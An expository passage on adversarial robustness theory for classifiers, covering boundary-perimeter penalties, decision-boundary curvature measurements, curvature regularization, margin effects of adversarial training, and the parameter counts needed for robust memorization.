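With such a vote, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to the VC dimension. Up to a constant factor, ordinary learning needs the same number for the worst possible data distribution. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same upper bound and extended it to cases where no member of the family is perfectly robust. The bound is compatible with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues because their data are far from the worst case. Linear classifiers in d dimensions can require a number of examples proportional to d for both ordinary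 and robust learning, while the Gaussian classes need one example for accuracy and at most about √d for robustness.

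## Adversarial training as a penalty on the length of the decision boundary

Requiring robustness can change which classifier is best, even with unlimited data and capacity. If a learner knows the whole distribution and can choose any decision regions, the most robust choice is a compromise between low standard error and a short decision boundary.

### Boundary error as a weighted perimeter

Take two classes, 0 and 1, and let A be the region where the classifier answers 1. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write

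adversarial error of A = standard error of A + ε · Per(A),

where ε · Per(A) is the sum of two probabilities:

- that an input has label 0 and lies outside A but within ε of it
- that an input has label 1 and lies inside A but within ε of its edge.

Together these make up the boundary error, so the identity is the same as in the TRADES paper. The new part is interpreting Per(A) as a perimeter. The inputs it counts lie in two strips of width ε, one on each side of the boundary. Only correctly classified inputs count, which are those with label 0 in the outer strip and label 1 in the inner strip, because the others are already misclassified. The probability of a thin strip is roughly its width times its length times the density of inputs, so dividing by ε leaves a length weighted by density.

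Bungert and Stinson (2022) proved in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that Per(A) converges to a weighted length of the decision boundary (or surface area, in three or more dimensions) as ε shrinks to zero. If several classifiers share the lowest standard error, the most robust classifiers approach one with the shortest weighted boundary as ε shrinks.

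Bungert and colleagues also showed that the search for the best region can be turned into a convex problem by letting the classifier output any number between 0 and 1. The lowest achievable value stays the same, and thresholding an optimal output gives an optimal region. Image processing uses similar penalties to remove noise from pictures. The convex problem is still hard to solve because the search for the worst change makes the objective non-differentiable. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, derive formulas that could support a rigorous algorithm. They point out that Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for the gradients in adversarial training, requires a unique worst change for each input, which is too strong an assumption for most real tasks.

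### When a small island is worth keeping

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a line segment of length 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.6 inside an interior interval of width h and with probability 0.4 outside it. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it, so its standard error is 40%. The adversary can move each input by up to 0.01.

Erasing an island of width h by answering 0 everywhere raises the error on it from 40% to 60%, which adds 0.2h to the standard error. Keeping the island creates two boundary points, and the adversary can change the classifier's answer on inputs within 0.01 of either one. The classifier classifies 60% of these inputs correctly, so the boundary error is 2 × (0.006 + 0.006) = 0.024. Erasing is better when 0.2h is less than 0.024, so the most robust classifier erases every island narrower than 0.12, or 12 times the adversary's radius.

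Erasing an island of width 0.1 raises the standard error by 2 percentage points, from 40% to 42%, but lowers the adversarial error by only 0.4 points, from 42.4% to 42%.

If the island is wide enough to keep, its ends have no single best position. Moving an end by up to 0.01 in either direction raises the standard error by as much as it lowers the boundary error. Classifiers with islands of any width from h − 0.02 to h + 0.02 are therefore tied as the most robust, although their standard errors differ by up to 0.4 percentage points. Bungert and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the most robust regions always include a smallest and a largest one.

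Islands are harder to keep in high dimensions. For a round island of radius R in d dimensions with the same label probabilities, the best version to keep has radius R − ε, and it beats erasing only if

(1 − 2ε/R)^d > 2/3.

At a radius of 0.01, the island's diameter must exceed about 0.22 in two dimensions and about 9.9 in 100 dimensions. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, where the adversary can reach it.

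### Thin parts and corners

Removing some parts of A, the region where the classifier predicts label 1, never raises the adversarial error. If a protrusion of A is narrower than 2ε, every point in it is within ε of the outside, so the adversary can push every input with label 1 out of it. The protrusion also gives the adversary somewhere to push nearby inputs with label 0. The same argument applies to any part of A that lies outside every ball of radius ε contained in A and, by symmetry, to filling in narrow inlets of the other class.

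Bungert and colleagues used related arguments to prove that under an l2 adversary there is always a most robust region whose boundary changes direction continuously, with no corners, even if the Bayes region is jagged or the distribution consists of a finite set of training points. They suggest that this matters when choosing a model, because the size of network needed to approximate a region depends on how smooth it is.

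The penalty does not imply that robust classifiers generally need less capacity. The perimeter is weighted by the inputs near the boundary, so a boundary that stays more than ε from all the data incurs no penalty, however long and twisted it is. In Nakkiran's voting task, the fragile linear vote has a flat boundary, while the robust rounded vote has a jagged one with no inputs within 0.5 of it. The jagged boundary therefore has a weighted perimeter of zero at that radius, even though it is more complicated.

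### How the boundary moves as the radius grows

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, followed the most robust region as ε increases from zero, starting from the Bayes region. On a line, suppose that the region ends on the right at b. Moving b slightly to the right protects some inputs with label 1 near b − ε and exposes some with label 0 near b + ε. At the best position the two effects balance:

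ρ₁(b − ε) = ρ₀(b + ε),

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the densities of inputs with each label, including how common the label is. At ε = 0 this is the condition for the Bayes boundary.

In one of their examples, the classes are equally common and normally distributed. Class 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 between −2.57 and 1.24. With ε = 0.2, the condition puts these boundary points at about −3.10 and 1.39 instead. A boundary in one dimension has no curvature, so the points can reduce the weighted perimeter only by moving to where inputs are sparser.

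In more dimensions, the boundary can also get shorter. Where the region bulges outwards, the outer strip is longer than the inner one, so moving inwards exposes fewer inputs. When ε first rises above zero, the boundary moves outwards at the speed

−(ρH + ∂ρ/∂ν) / (∂(ρ₀ − ρ₁)/∂ν).

Here ρ = ρ₀ + ρ₁ is the density of all inputs, H is the boundary's total curvature (positive where the region bulges), and ∂/∂ν is the rate of change in the outward direction. (The published formula reverses the sign of the denominator, which contradicts the paper's one-dimensional version.) The term with H pulls bulges in and fills dents, and the other term in the numerator moves the boundary towards regions with less data. The denominator measures how quickly the evidence shifts from one class to the other across the boundary. If it shifts quickly, moving the boundary increases the standard error more, so the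 boundary moves slowly.

As ε grows, the decision boundary can move gradually and then vanish suddenly. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and an input at distance s from the centre has label 0 with probability s. The Bayes classifier answers 1 within a distance of 0.5 from the centre. In the most robust classifier, the radius of this inner disc at first shrinks at the same rate as ε grows, and it is about 0.44 at ε = 0.05. Once ε reaches about 0.089, where the radius is about 0.35, removing the disc gives a lower adversarial error than keeping it, and the most robust classifier answers 0 everywhere. In the d-dimensional version, which García Trillos and Murray analyse, the radius initially shrinks d − 1 times as fast as ε grows, because the boundary curves in d − 1 directions.

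The balance condition guarantees only that no small movement of the boundary helps. To prove that a region is the best overall, García Trillos and Murray pair inputs of opposite classes. If two such inputs are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. For equally common classes,

lowest possible adversarial error = ½ × the largest share of inputs that such pairs can include.

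Earlier papers had proved this equality, and García Trillos and Murray extended it to unequal classes. In one dimension, they used it to show that the moving boundary points give the most robust classifier for all sufficiently small ε. In higher dimensions, their proof assumes that the moving boundary stays smooth.

Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, removed that limitation by changing the training procedure. Training runs in rounds, each with a small radius ε. Each round penalises the region's perimeter and any change from the previous region, with a larger penalty for changes farther from the previous boundary. If the penalty did not grow with distance, a smooth region would never move when ε is small. As ε shrinks and the number of rounds grows, the boundary follows a mean curvature flow, in which every point moves at a speed set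 by the local curvature, plus a drift towards sparser data.

With evenly spread inputs in the plane, a circle of radius R shrinks at speed 1/R and disappears at time R²/2. A circle that starts with radius 0.1 disappears at time 0.005, and one that starts with radius 0.2 disappears at time 0.02. Thin protrusions also retreat quickly because their tips are sharply curved. The theorem requires a smooth Bayes boundary and covers the flow until its first singularity, such as an island vanishing or a narrow neck breaking.

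Neither result describes how gradient descent changes a neural network, although Paiton and colleagues did measure flatter boundaries after adversarial training.

### How far the robust region is from the Bayes region

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, limit the total movement. They use the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of one region to the other region, taken in both directions and within a fixed bounded window. For ε up to 1, the distance between the most robust region and the Bayes region is at most

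- C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp cusps
- C₁ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, meaning that its direction changes at a bounded rate.

The constants C₀ and C₁ do not depend on ε. The result holds for any norm, but the meaning of "smooth" depends on the norm, and a cube counts as smooth under l-infinity. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). With ε = 0.01, d = 10 and all constants set to 1, the earlier bound is 0.68, and the new ones are 0.1 and 0.01. The new bounds apply to classifiers of any complexity, while Nakkiran's inequality covers only simple votes.

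The theorem assumes that the class densities are continuous and change at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary. It also assumes that inputs occur everywhere, so the classes have no empty gap between them, unlike the concentric spheres. Finally, the difference between the class densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, so that the Bayes classifier is unique.

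The distance between the regions can be large even when their standard errors differ little. Morris and colleagues illustrate the √ε rate with a right-angled corner, where the difference between the class densities equals the distance to the Bayes boundary. Their simplified adversarial error is the standard error plus ε times the ordinary length of the boundary. Rounding the corner with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by about 0.43r and raises the standard error by about 0.019r³. The r that minimizes the adversarial error is about 2.7√ε. At ε = 0.01, the tip of the corner moves by about 0.11, but the standard error rises by only about 0.0004. Making ε 100 times smaller reduces the tip's movement tenfold and the added standard error a thousandfold.

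The difference can be even larger when an island disappears. If the island was far from the rest of its region, the Hausdorff distance is large even if the island contained hardly any inputs. The theorem allows for this because its constants depend on the distribution and can be large enough to cover any radius at which an island disappears.

The most robust classifier has the lowest sum of standard and boundary error, so its standard error can exceed the Bayes classifier's by at most the Bayes classifier's boundary error. If that boundary error is small, the most robust classifier is nearly as accurate as the Bayes classifier on clean inputs.

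The constants also depend on the dimension. In the smooth case, C₁ is at most proportional to d if the other properties of the densities stay fixed. In the Lipschitz case, the main step of the proof gives a distance proportional to √(dε), and norms other than l2 can add further factors. For CIFAR-10 at the usual l2 radius of 0.5, dε is 1,536, while the cube that contains all possible images has a diagonal of only about 55. The smooth bound is therefore uninformative for such images unless the remaining constant is very small.

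Morris and colleagues prove similar bounds for a classifier fitted to n training examples, provided that both classes have at least some minimum density throughout a bounded domain. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires about ε^(−3d/2) examples in the Lipschitz case and slightly more than ε^(−2d) in the smooth case. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these are 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰. Morris and colleagues attribute the excess in the smooth case to their method of proof and think that roughly ε^(−d) examples should be enough, which is 10¹⁰ here but still grows exponentially with d.

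### Error rates when the learner has n examples

In their 2026 paper on nonparametric classification, Zhang and colleagues measure error directly. They compare every classifier with the standard error of the Bayes classifier. Let E₀ be the amount by which a classifier's standard error exceeds this benchmark, E the amount by which its adversarial error does, and B the probability that an input lies within ε of a point with a different assigned label. Then

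½(E₀ + B) ≤ E ≤ E₀ + B.

To prove this, we consider a single input x whose more probable label has probability ½ + Δ. If x is not near the boundary, the adversary cannot change its classification, and x contributes equally to E and E₀. If x is near the boundary, the adversary can always force an error, and x contributes ½ + Δ to E, 1 to B, and either 0 or 2Δ to E₀. Since Δ is at most ½, both inequalities hold for each input and therefore on average. For the Bayes classifier in the island example, E₀ = 0, B = 0.04 and E = 0.024, which is between the bounds of 0.02 and 0.04.

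Zhang and colleagues then ask how small an excess adversarial error a learner can guarantee across a whole class of distributions. Two numbers describe the class, besides the requirement that inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with density bounded above and below. The smoothness β describes how gradually the probability of label 1 changes with the input. At β = 1 it changes at a bounded rate, and smaller values allow rougher changes. The margin exponent α limits ambiguous inputs, since the share whose label probability is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^α. If the smoothness is the same in every direction, the best guarantee is of order

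n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(ε).

The first term is the usual one for learning from n examples. The second comes from the adversary and remains even if the learner knows the distribution.

| Case | ψ(ε) |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | ε log(1/ε) |
| All other cases | ε |

If smoothness differs between directions, the first term uses the harmonic mean of the smoothness values and ψ uses the smallest. Extra smoothness outside the least smooth direction therefore makes learning easier but does not reduce the adversary's effect.

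The power of ε in the first row comes from islands. On an island of width h, the label probability can differ from one half by about h^β, so erasing the island adds about h^(β+1) to the error, while keeping it adds about ε. In the hardest distributions these two amounts are equal, so the islands have width h = ε^(1/(β+1)). The margin condition allows about h^(αβ−1) such islands, and multiplying this number by ε gives the rate in the table. With β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 0.0001, there are about ten islands of width 0.01, and the unavoidable added error is about 0.001, ten times the radius.

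A learner can reach the best rate by dividing the input space into cells, fitting a polynomial to the labels in each cell and making the cells wide enough to smooth over such islands. Zhang and colleagues choose the cell widths by measuring adversarial error on held-out data. They tested the method on 569 breast tumours, each described by three measurements rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its test error, averaged over radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained neural network and 7.0% for TRADES.

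Learners that aim for the best standard error must keep more of the islands. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost of the adversary when the excess standard error may not exceed a budget s, for β at most 1 and αβ below 1. With β = 1 and α = ½, that cost is of order

- √ε if s is below ε^(3/2)
- ε · s^(−1/3) if s is between ε^(3/2) and ε^(3/4)
- ε^(3/4) if s is larger.

At ε = 0.0001 and with enough data, raising the budget from one in a million to one in a thousand reduces this cost from about 0.01 to 0.001. Larger budgets do not improve the rate further.

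For some radii, therefore, no learner can achieve both the best standard rate and the best adversarial rate. In one dimension with the same β and α, this happens when ε is much larger than n^(−2/3) but tends to zero as n grows. For ε = n^(−1/2), a learner with the best standard rate can guarantee an excess adversarial error of order n^(−1/3) at best, while a learner without that requirement can achieve n^(−3/8). The ratio grows without limit, but only as n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million examples. Both rates are worst-case guarantees over the class of distributions, so a learner may face no such conflict on a particular task.

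## Decision boundaries measured before and after adversarial training

The perimeter theory predicts smoother boundaries for an ideal learner that knows the whole data distribution. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundaries of their two ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained normally and the other adversarially.

### Searching for the boundary in 50 directions

No picture can show a whole boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so the method explores the surroundings of one test image at a time. It first looks for the shortest change δ that makes the network misclassify the image x, by minimising

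1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖₂

over changes that cause an error and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, and κ sets how much the length of the change counts. The search then starts again, with the added condition that the new change must be at right angles to all earlier ones. After 50 rounds it has 50 perpendicular directions, roughly in order of distance to the boundary. To see what lies between them, Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random combinations of these directions and located the boundary along each.

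They applied this to 100 correctly classified test images, ten per class. For the first and tenth directions found, the table gives the share of these images that cross the boundary when moved a given l2 distance.

| Length of change | Ordinary network, first direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
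| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

Interpolating between the rows gives a median distance to the boundary of about 0.11 for the ordinary network and 0.84 for the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training moved the boundary roughly seven times as far away. The results clearly show this increase, although the abstract could be read as saying that distances shrink. As with any attack, the distances are upper bounds and the shares in the table are lower bounds. Each direction also depends on the ones found before it.

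The ordinary network's boundary is within 0.25 of most images in at least ten perpendicular directions. It must bend around the image or consist of several pieces, because a single flat surface would be reached only by the first direction and would run parallel to the others. Between the directions, the distance to the boundary usually grows slowly and smoothly, which Paiton and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets. They had to leave out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the allowed pixel values. For the ordinary network, these could be as many as 60% of the random directions.

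On MNIST, a change of length 2 in the first direction fooled the ordinary network on 98% of 500 test images and the adversarially trained one on 30%. Retraining the MNIST networks from five random starting points made little difference. The CIFAR-10 results come from only one network of each kind.

### How much flatter the boundary becomes

A surface in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Each measures how sharply the surface bends in one direction and equals one over the radius of the best-fitting circle, so a flat surface has curvatures of zero. Paiton and colleagues computed these curvatures for the boundary between two classes, defined as the set of points where the network gives both classes the same score. The calculation requires second derivatives, so they replaced the usual ReLU units with a smooth alternative, which had little effect on either network's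 accuracy.

The paper measured the boundary's curvature at ten points for each of 50 images. Adversarial training brought the curvatures much closer to zero. The paper shows their values only in graphs, so an exact reduction can't be compared with the sevenfold increase in distance. The flattening was clearest in the directions the attack found and weaker in random ones. It was also stronger near the images than at boundary points between two test images. The adversarially trained network's boundary still bent both ways, like a saddle, at every point measured.

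The flattening seems to conflict with the common view, shared by Wang and colleagues, that adversarial training raises standard error by making decision boundaries more complicated. Both could be true, because a principal curvature describes the boundary only at a single point. A boundary can be nearly flat at most points near the data and still bend around more training images.

### Architecture and neighbouring classes

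Paiton and colleagues repeated the comparison with two copies of a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, one trained normally and the other adversarially. After normal training, the larger and smaller networks had boundaries at nearly the same distance from the images. After adversarial training, the larger network had more distant boundaries, as expected from its lower adversarial error. Both differences were much smaller than the difference between normal and adversarial training, so the training method mattered more than the architecture or the standard error. The evidence for curvature is weaker than for distance because the curvature check on the large networks used only ten images, with eight directions for each.

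Adversarial training also changed which classes lie across the boundary. For each image, the researchers computed the entropy of the wrong labels reached along the 50 directions. Entropy is higher when the labels are more varied and more evenly mixed. In the ResNet-50 networks, average entropy rose from 1.52 to 1.70, with increases in eight of the ten classes. In the larger networks, it rose less, from 1.59 to 1.66, with increases in six classes. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in one architecture but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the other. With ten images per class, these results are at best evidence of a tendency for entropy to increase.

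Paiton and colleagues conclude that, after adversarial training, the classes near an image are less informative about what it resembles. Yet the changes needed to fool the robust network looked more meaningful. For example, some ships that it misclassified as cars had acquired wheel-like shapes.

### Curvature of the loss, and a penalty on it

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues had already linked flatness to robustness in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial images for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, and cross-sections of its decision boundary looked flatter afterwards. They measured the curvature of the loss as the pixel values change, not the curvature of the boundary, and this also fell sharply. The two are related but not the same. For example, a linear classifier has a flat boundary but a curved cross-entropy loss.

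When the loss is nearly linear around an image, its gradient at the image points towards the worst change, and an attacker gains little from many small steps. At an l-infinity radius of 4/255, the original network had an adversarial error of 62.0% under a one-step attack and 99.8% under a twenty-step attack. The fine-tuned network's error was 39.0% with one step and 43.1% with twenty.

To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let g be the length of the gradient, ν the loss's largest curvature in any direction, and c the rise in loss that produces an error. The shortest successful change then has a length of at least

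(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 ),

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. With g = c = 1, the value is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.25 when ν = 24. More curvature therefore means less robustness, provided that the gradient and c stay the same.

They then developed CURE, a method that penalises curvature directly. For each training image, CURE computes the gradient of the loss at the image and at a point a short step away in the direction of the gradient's sign. The penalty is the squared difference between the two gradients, which is zero if the loss is linear along that step. Fine-tuning with this penalty uses no adversarial images. The adversarial errors below are for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, under 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

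| Network | Training | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 5.1% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 20.6% | 56.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 5.4% | 100% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 16.9% | 58.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 12.7% | 54.2% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, and standard error rose too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in robustness either to effects beyond second derivatives or to poorly chosen settings. They conclude that lower curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks and is not a by-product. Their experiment is better evidence for this than a correlation would be, because they lowered the curvature directly and robustness increased. But fine-tuning changes every weight, so it may also have changed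 the gradients and margins, and the theorem holds only if those stay fixed. Nobody has yet separated the effect of flatness from the effects of everything else that changes with it.

Later work proved the link between curvature and robustness for some networks. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper limit on a network's curvature from its layers and uses it to certify that no input change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. Training can then penalise that limit to keep the curvature low.

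Paiton and colleagues tested earlier formulas for the curvature of the boundary itself on spheres, whose curvature is known, and report that the formulas were wrong. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150 on average, and one published by Poole and colleagues in 2016 was off by 0.1. The first formula, as printed, omits a step that scales the gradient to length 1. The second is much less wrong than this test suggests, because an error of 0.1 is exactly what results if the formula returns nine correct curvatures and one superfluous zero, which would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier papers may have computed correct values for their own cases. The sphere test doesn't apply to CURE, which penalises the curvature of the loss, not of the boundary.

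### Margins wider than robustness requires

The ResNet-50 comparison cannot explain why standard error nearly doubled, because it covers only images that both networks classified correctly. Other studies looked for the cause in the margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. According to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), ordinary training increases the smallest margin but reduces the average one. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tracked the boundary during adversarial training and found that it moved away from some vulnerable images but closer to others, so adversarial training does not simply reverse the effect of ordinary training.

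Adversarial training can also move the decision boundary too far. To be robust at radius ε, a network needs a margin of just over ε around each image. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin in certain directions by more than robustness requires. The extra margin for one class takes space from another, and the network mislabels ordinary images of the second class that lie in that space. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the excess margin affects more images as the training radius grows, especially images near the boundary.

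Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), limits the margin by adding training images that lie beyond the adversarial ones. According to *HALO* (2025), the method first finds an adversarial change δ to a training image x and trains the network to keep the original label at x + δ. It then adds a helper image at x + 2δ, with the label that an ordinary network assigns to x + δ. If x shows a cat and the ordinary network labels x + δ a dog, the new network learns to label x + δ a cat and x + 2δ a dog, so its boundary should cross somewhere between them. The helper label is usually wrong, since a person would still see a cat at x + 2δ, but it stops the cat region from spreading further.

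*Helper-based Adversarial Training* (HAT), Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code repository, lists a standard error of 15.1% and an adversarial error of 50.9% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both errors are about two percentage points lower than those of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, though the training set-ups differ. HALO reports that HAT has about the same robust accuracy as TRADES and a better balance between the two errors. If a change in training can lower standard error without raising adversarial error, part of the usual loss of accuracy comes from the training method rather than the data. HAT's standard error is still about three times that of an ordinary network.

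An experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests that some of the perturbation used in adversarial training adds little robustness. They identified the training images that a change of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, could push across the decision boundary. Limiting the adversary to that smaller radius for these images, or leaving them unaltered, hardly changed the network's robustness. Standard accuracy was higher with the small changes than with none. Weakening the adversary for all the other images instead made the network far less robust.

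### Robust to changes that matter

A region can also become so wide that it includes images whose true class has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what people see but not the network's output. Such changes exist because l2 and l-infinity distances match human perception poorly. In one ImageNet photograph, a change with an l2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is barely visible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will give both the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label.

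They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it within an l-infinity limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled all the altered images, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new digit. At a limit of 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%.

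On the altered images that people now read differently, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network adversarially trained at radius 0.3. When changes to the images were limited to 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%, but the program had changed how people read only 21 of its 100 images. Tramèr and colleagues also found that agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, starting at radii below 0.1.

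A certificate of robustness does not prevent these mistakes. One network was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer, as the usual definition of adversarial error does, so a network that still labels an image 3 after it has been changed into a 5 counts as robust.

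Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images if the data contain a pattern that is even more robust than the true class. Tramèr and colleagues give an example based on a task from Tsipras and colleagues. The true label is the sign of a feature that equals +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature equals +1 or −1 and has little to do with the label in general, but its sign matches the label in 99% of the collected data, perhaps because whoever assembled it left out unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99, although changing the first feature by just over 0.5 can reverse the true label. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is such a pattern, because it helps to identify an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than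 an ordinary network.

All the networks in the main comparison, robust or not, classified 99% of the unaltered digits correctly. Excessive insensitivity therefore did not raise standard error on MNIST, where such in-between digits hardly occur, but it would on data that contain them. On CIFAR-10 the usual radius of 8/255 is much less likely to change what an image shows, but some researchers have trained networks at 32/255, which is enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another.

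## How many parameters it takes to fit training data robustly

After adversarial training, the decision boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured lay much farther from the images. Keeping a boundary away from every training image takes capacity, and theorists have worked out bounds on how much. They study a task called robust memorization, in which a network receives n labelled training points and must give each point's label everywhere within a distance ε of that point, but can give any answer elsewhere.

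Capacity here mostly means the number of parameters, p. The networks use ReLU units. A running example uses the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 input dimensions. Unless stated otherwise, distances are l2 and the example ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

### Ordinary memorization

Fitting the data takes surprisingly few parameters when there is no adversary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network 12 units wide can fit n points with about √n parameters, plus d input weights, provided no two points are extremely close together. In the example, √n is about 224, so the input weights outnumber all the others.

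The network works like a lookup table. It projects the points onto a line and stretches the line until the points are at least 2 apart, which gives each point its own whole number. It then divides the points into roughly √n blocks and stores two very long numbers for each block, one containing the binary digits of the points' positions and the other containing those of their labels. For a given input, the network finds the right block, extracts the stored positions one by one until one matches, and outputs the corresponding label.

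This saves parameters by making each one extremely precise. With only two classes, the labels of 50,000 points contain 50,000 bits, so 224 weights would need more than 200 bits each. Vardi and colleagues proved that such precision is unavoidable. With ordinary 32-bit weights, a network would need at least 1,563.

A ReLU network needs at least on the order of √n parameters to fit any labels on n points, because it must have a VC dimension of at least n, and the VC dimension of a network with p parameters is at most of order p². Yang and Yang (2026) showed in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* that width and depth can substitute for each other, as long as their product is about √n. They also cite a 1997 result by Sontag that at least (n − 1)/2 parameters are needed if the points may be arbitrarily close together.

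The lookup table is fragile because the projection can put points of different classes almost on top of each other before it stretches the line. A tiny change to an input can then move it to another point's position.

### Why only the robustness ratio matters

Whether a radius is large or small depends on how far apart the classes are. The robustness ratio ρ is the radius divided by half the separation, where the separation is the smallest distance between training points with different labels. If ρ exceeds 1, two balls with different labels overlap, and no classifier can label every point in both correctly. If ρ equals 1, two such balls touch, and a network with a continuous output cannot jump from one label to the other at that point.

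Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, explain why nothing else about the two distances matters. Multiplying every training point by 10 also multiplies the separation by 10. A network that fitted the original points at radius ε will fit the new ones at radius 10ε if its first-layer weights are divided by 10. The number of parameters stays the same, and so does ρ. (Kim and colleagues write μ for the radius and ε for half the separation. Here ε is still the radius.)

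### Earlier bounds

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that robust memorization requires a VC dimension of order nd, while order n log n is enough for ordinary memorization. Their proof uses clusters of d points, each a small step from a common centre along a different axis. For any labelling of a cluster's points, a flat surface through the centre separates the two labels. Because the cluster is so small, a ball of radius ε on one side of the surface can contain all the positive points, and a second ball on the other side can contain all the negative points. A network that robustly fits the centres of these two balls therefore labels all d points correctly. Each cluster uses two training points, so n training points allow n/2 clusters, and the VC dimension is at least nd/2, or about 77 million in the example.

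Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, converted this into a lower bound on the number of parameters, p. Since the VC dimension is at most of order p², p must be at least of order √(nd), about 12,400 in the example. They did not say how large ρ has to be for this bound to hold. They also built a network with about nd non-zero parameters that fits the training data robustly whenever ρ is below ½.

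Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, found a construction for every ρ below 1, whose main version is for l-infinity changes. For each training point, the network computes a function that equals the point's label throughout the surrounding ball, is lower outside it, and is at most zero on every ball with a different label. It outputs the largest of these functions' values. The network is 2n + 1 layers deep because it handles the n training points one at a time, using two layers for each, and 3d + 1 units wide because it has to pass the whole d-dimensional input from layer to layer.

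Most of the weights in this network are zero. Yu and colleagues count only the nonzero weights, of which there are about 12nd, or 1.8 billion in the example. Kim and colleagues count the zeros too, because computers normally store them, and get a total of order nd². As ρ approaches 1, some of the weights become arbitrarily large.

A network can be much narrower if ρ is small. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, proved that a network of width k, for k from 7 to d + 5, can fit any n points robustly if

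ρ ≤ 0.15 · n^(−2/(k−6)) / √d.

In the example, a width of 28 is enough for a ρ of about 0.001. As the training set grows, the width only has to grow in proportion to log n to keep ρ the same.

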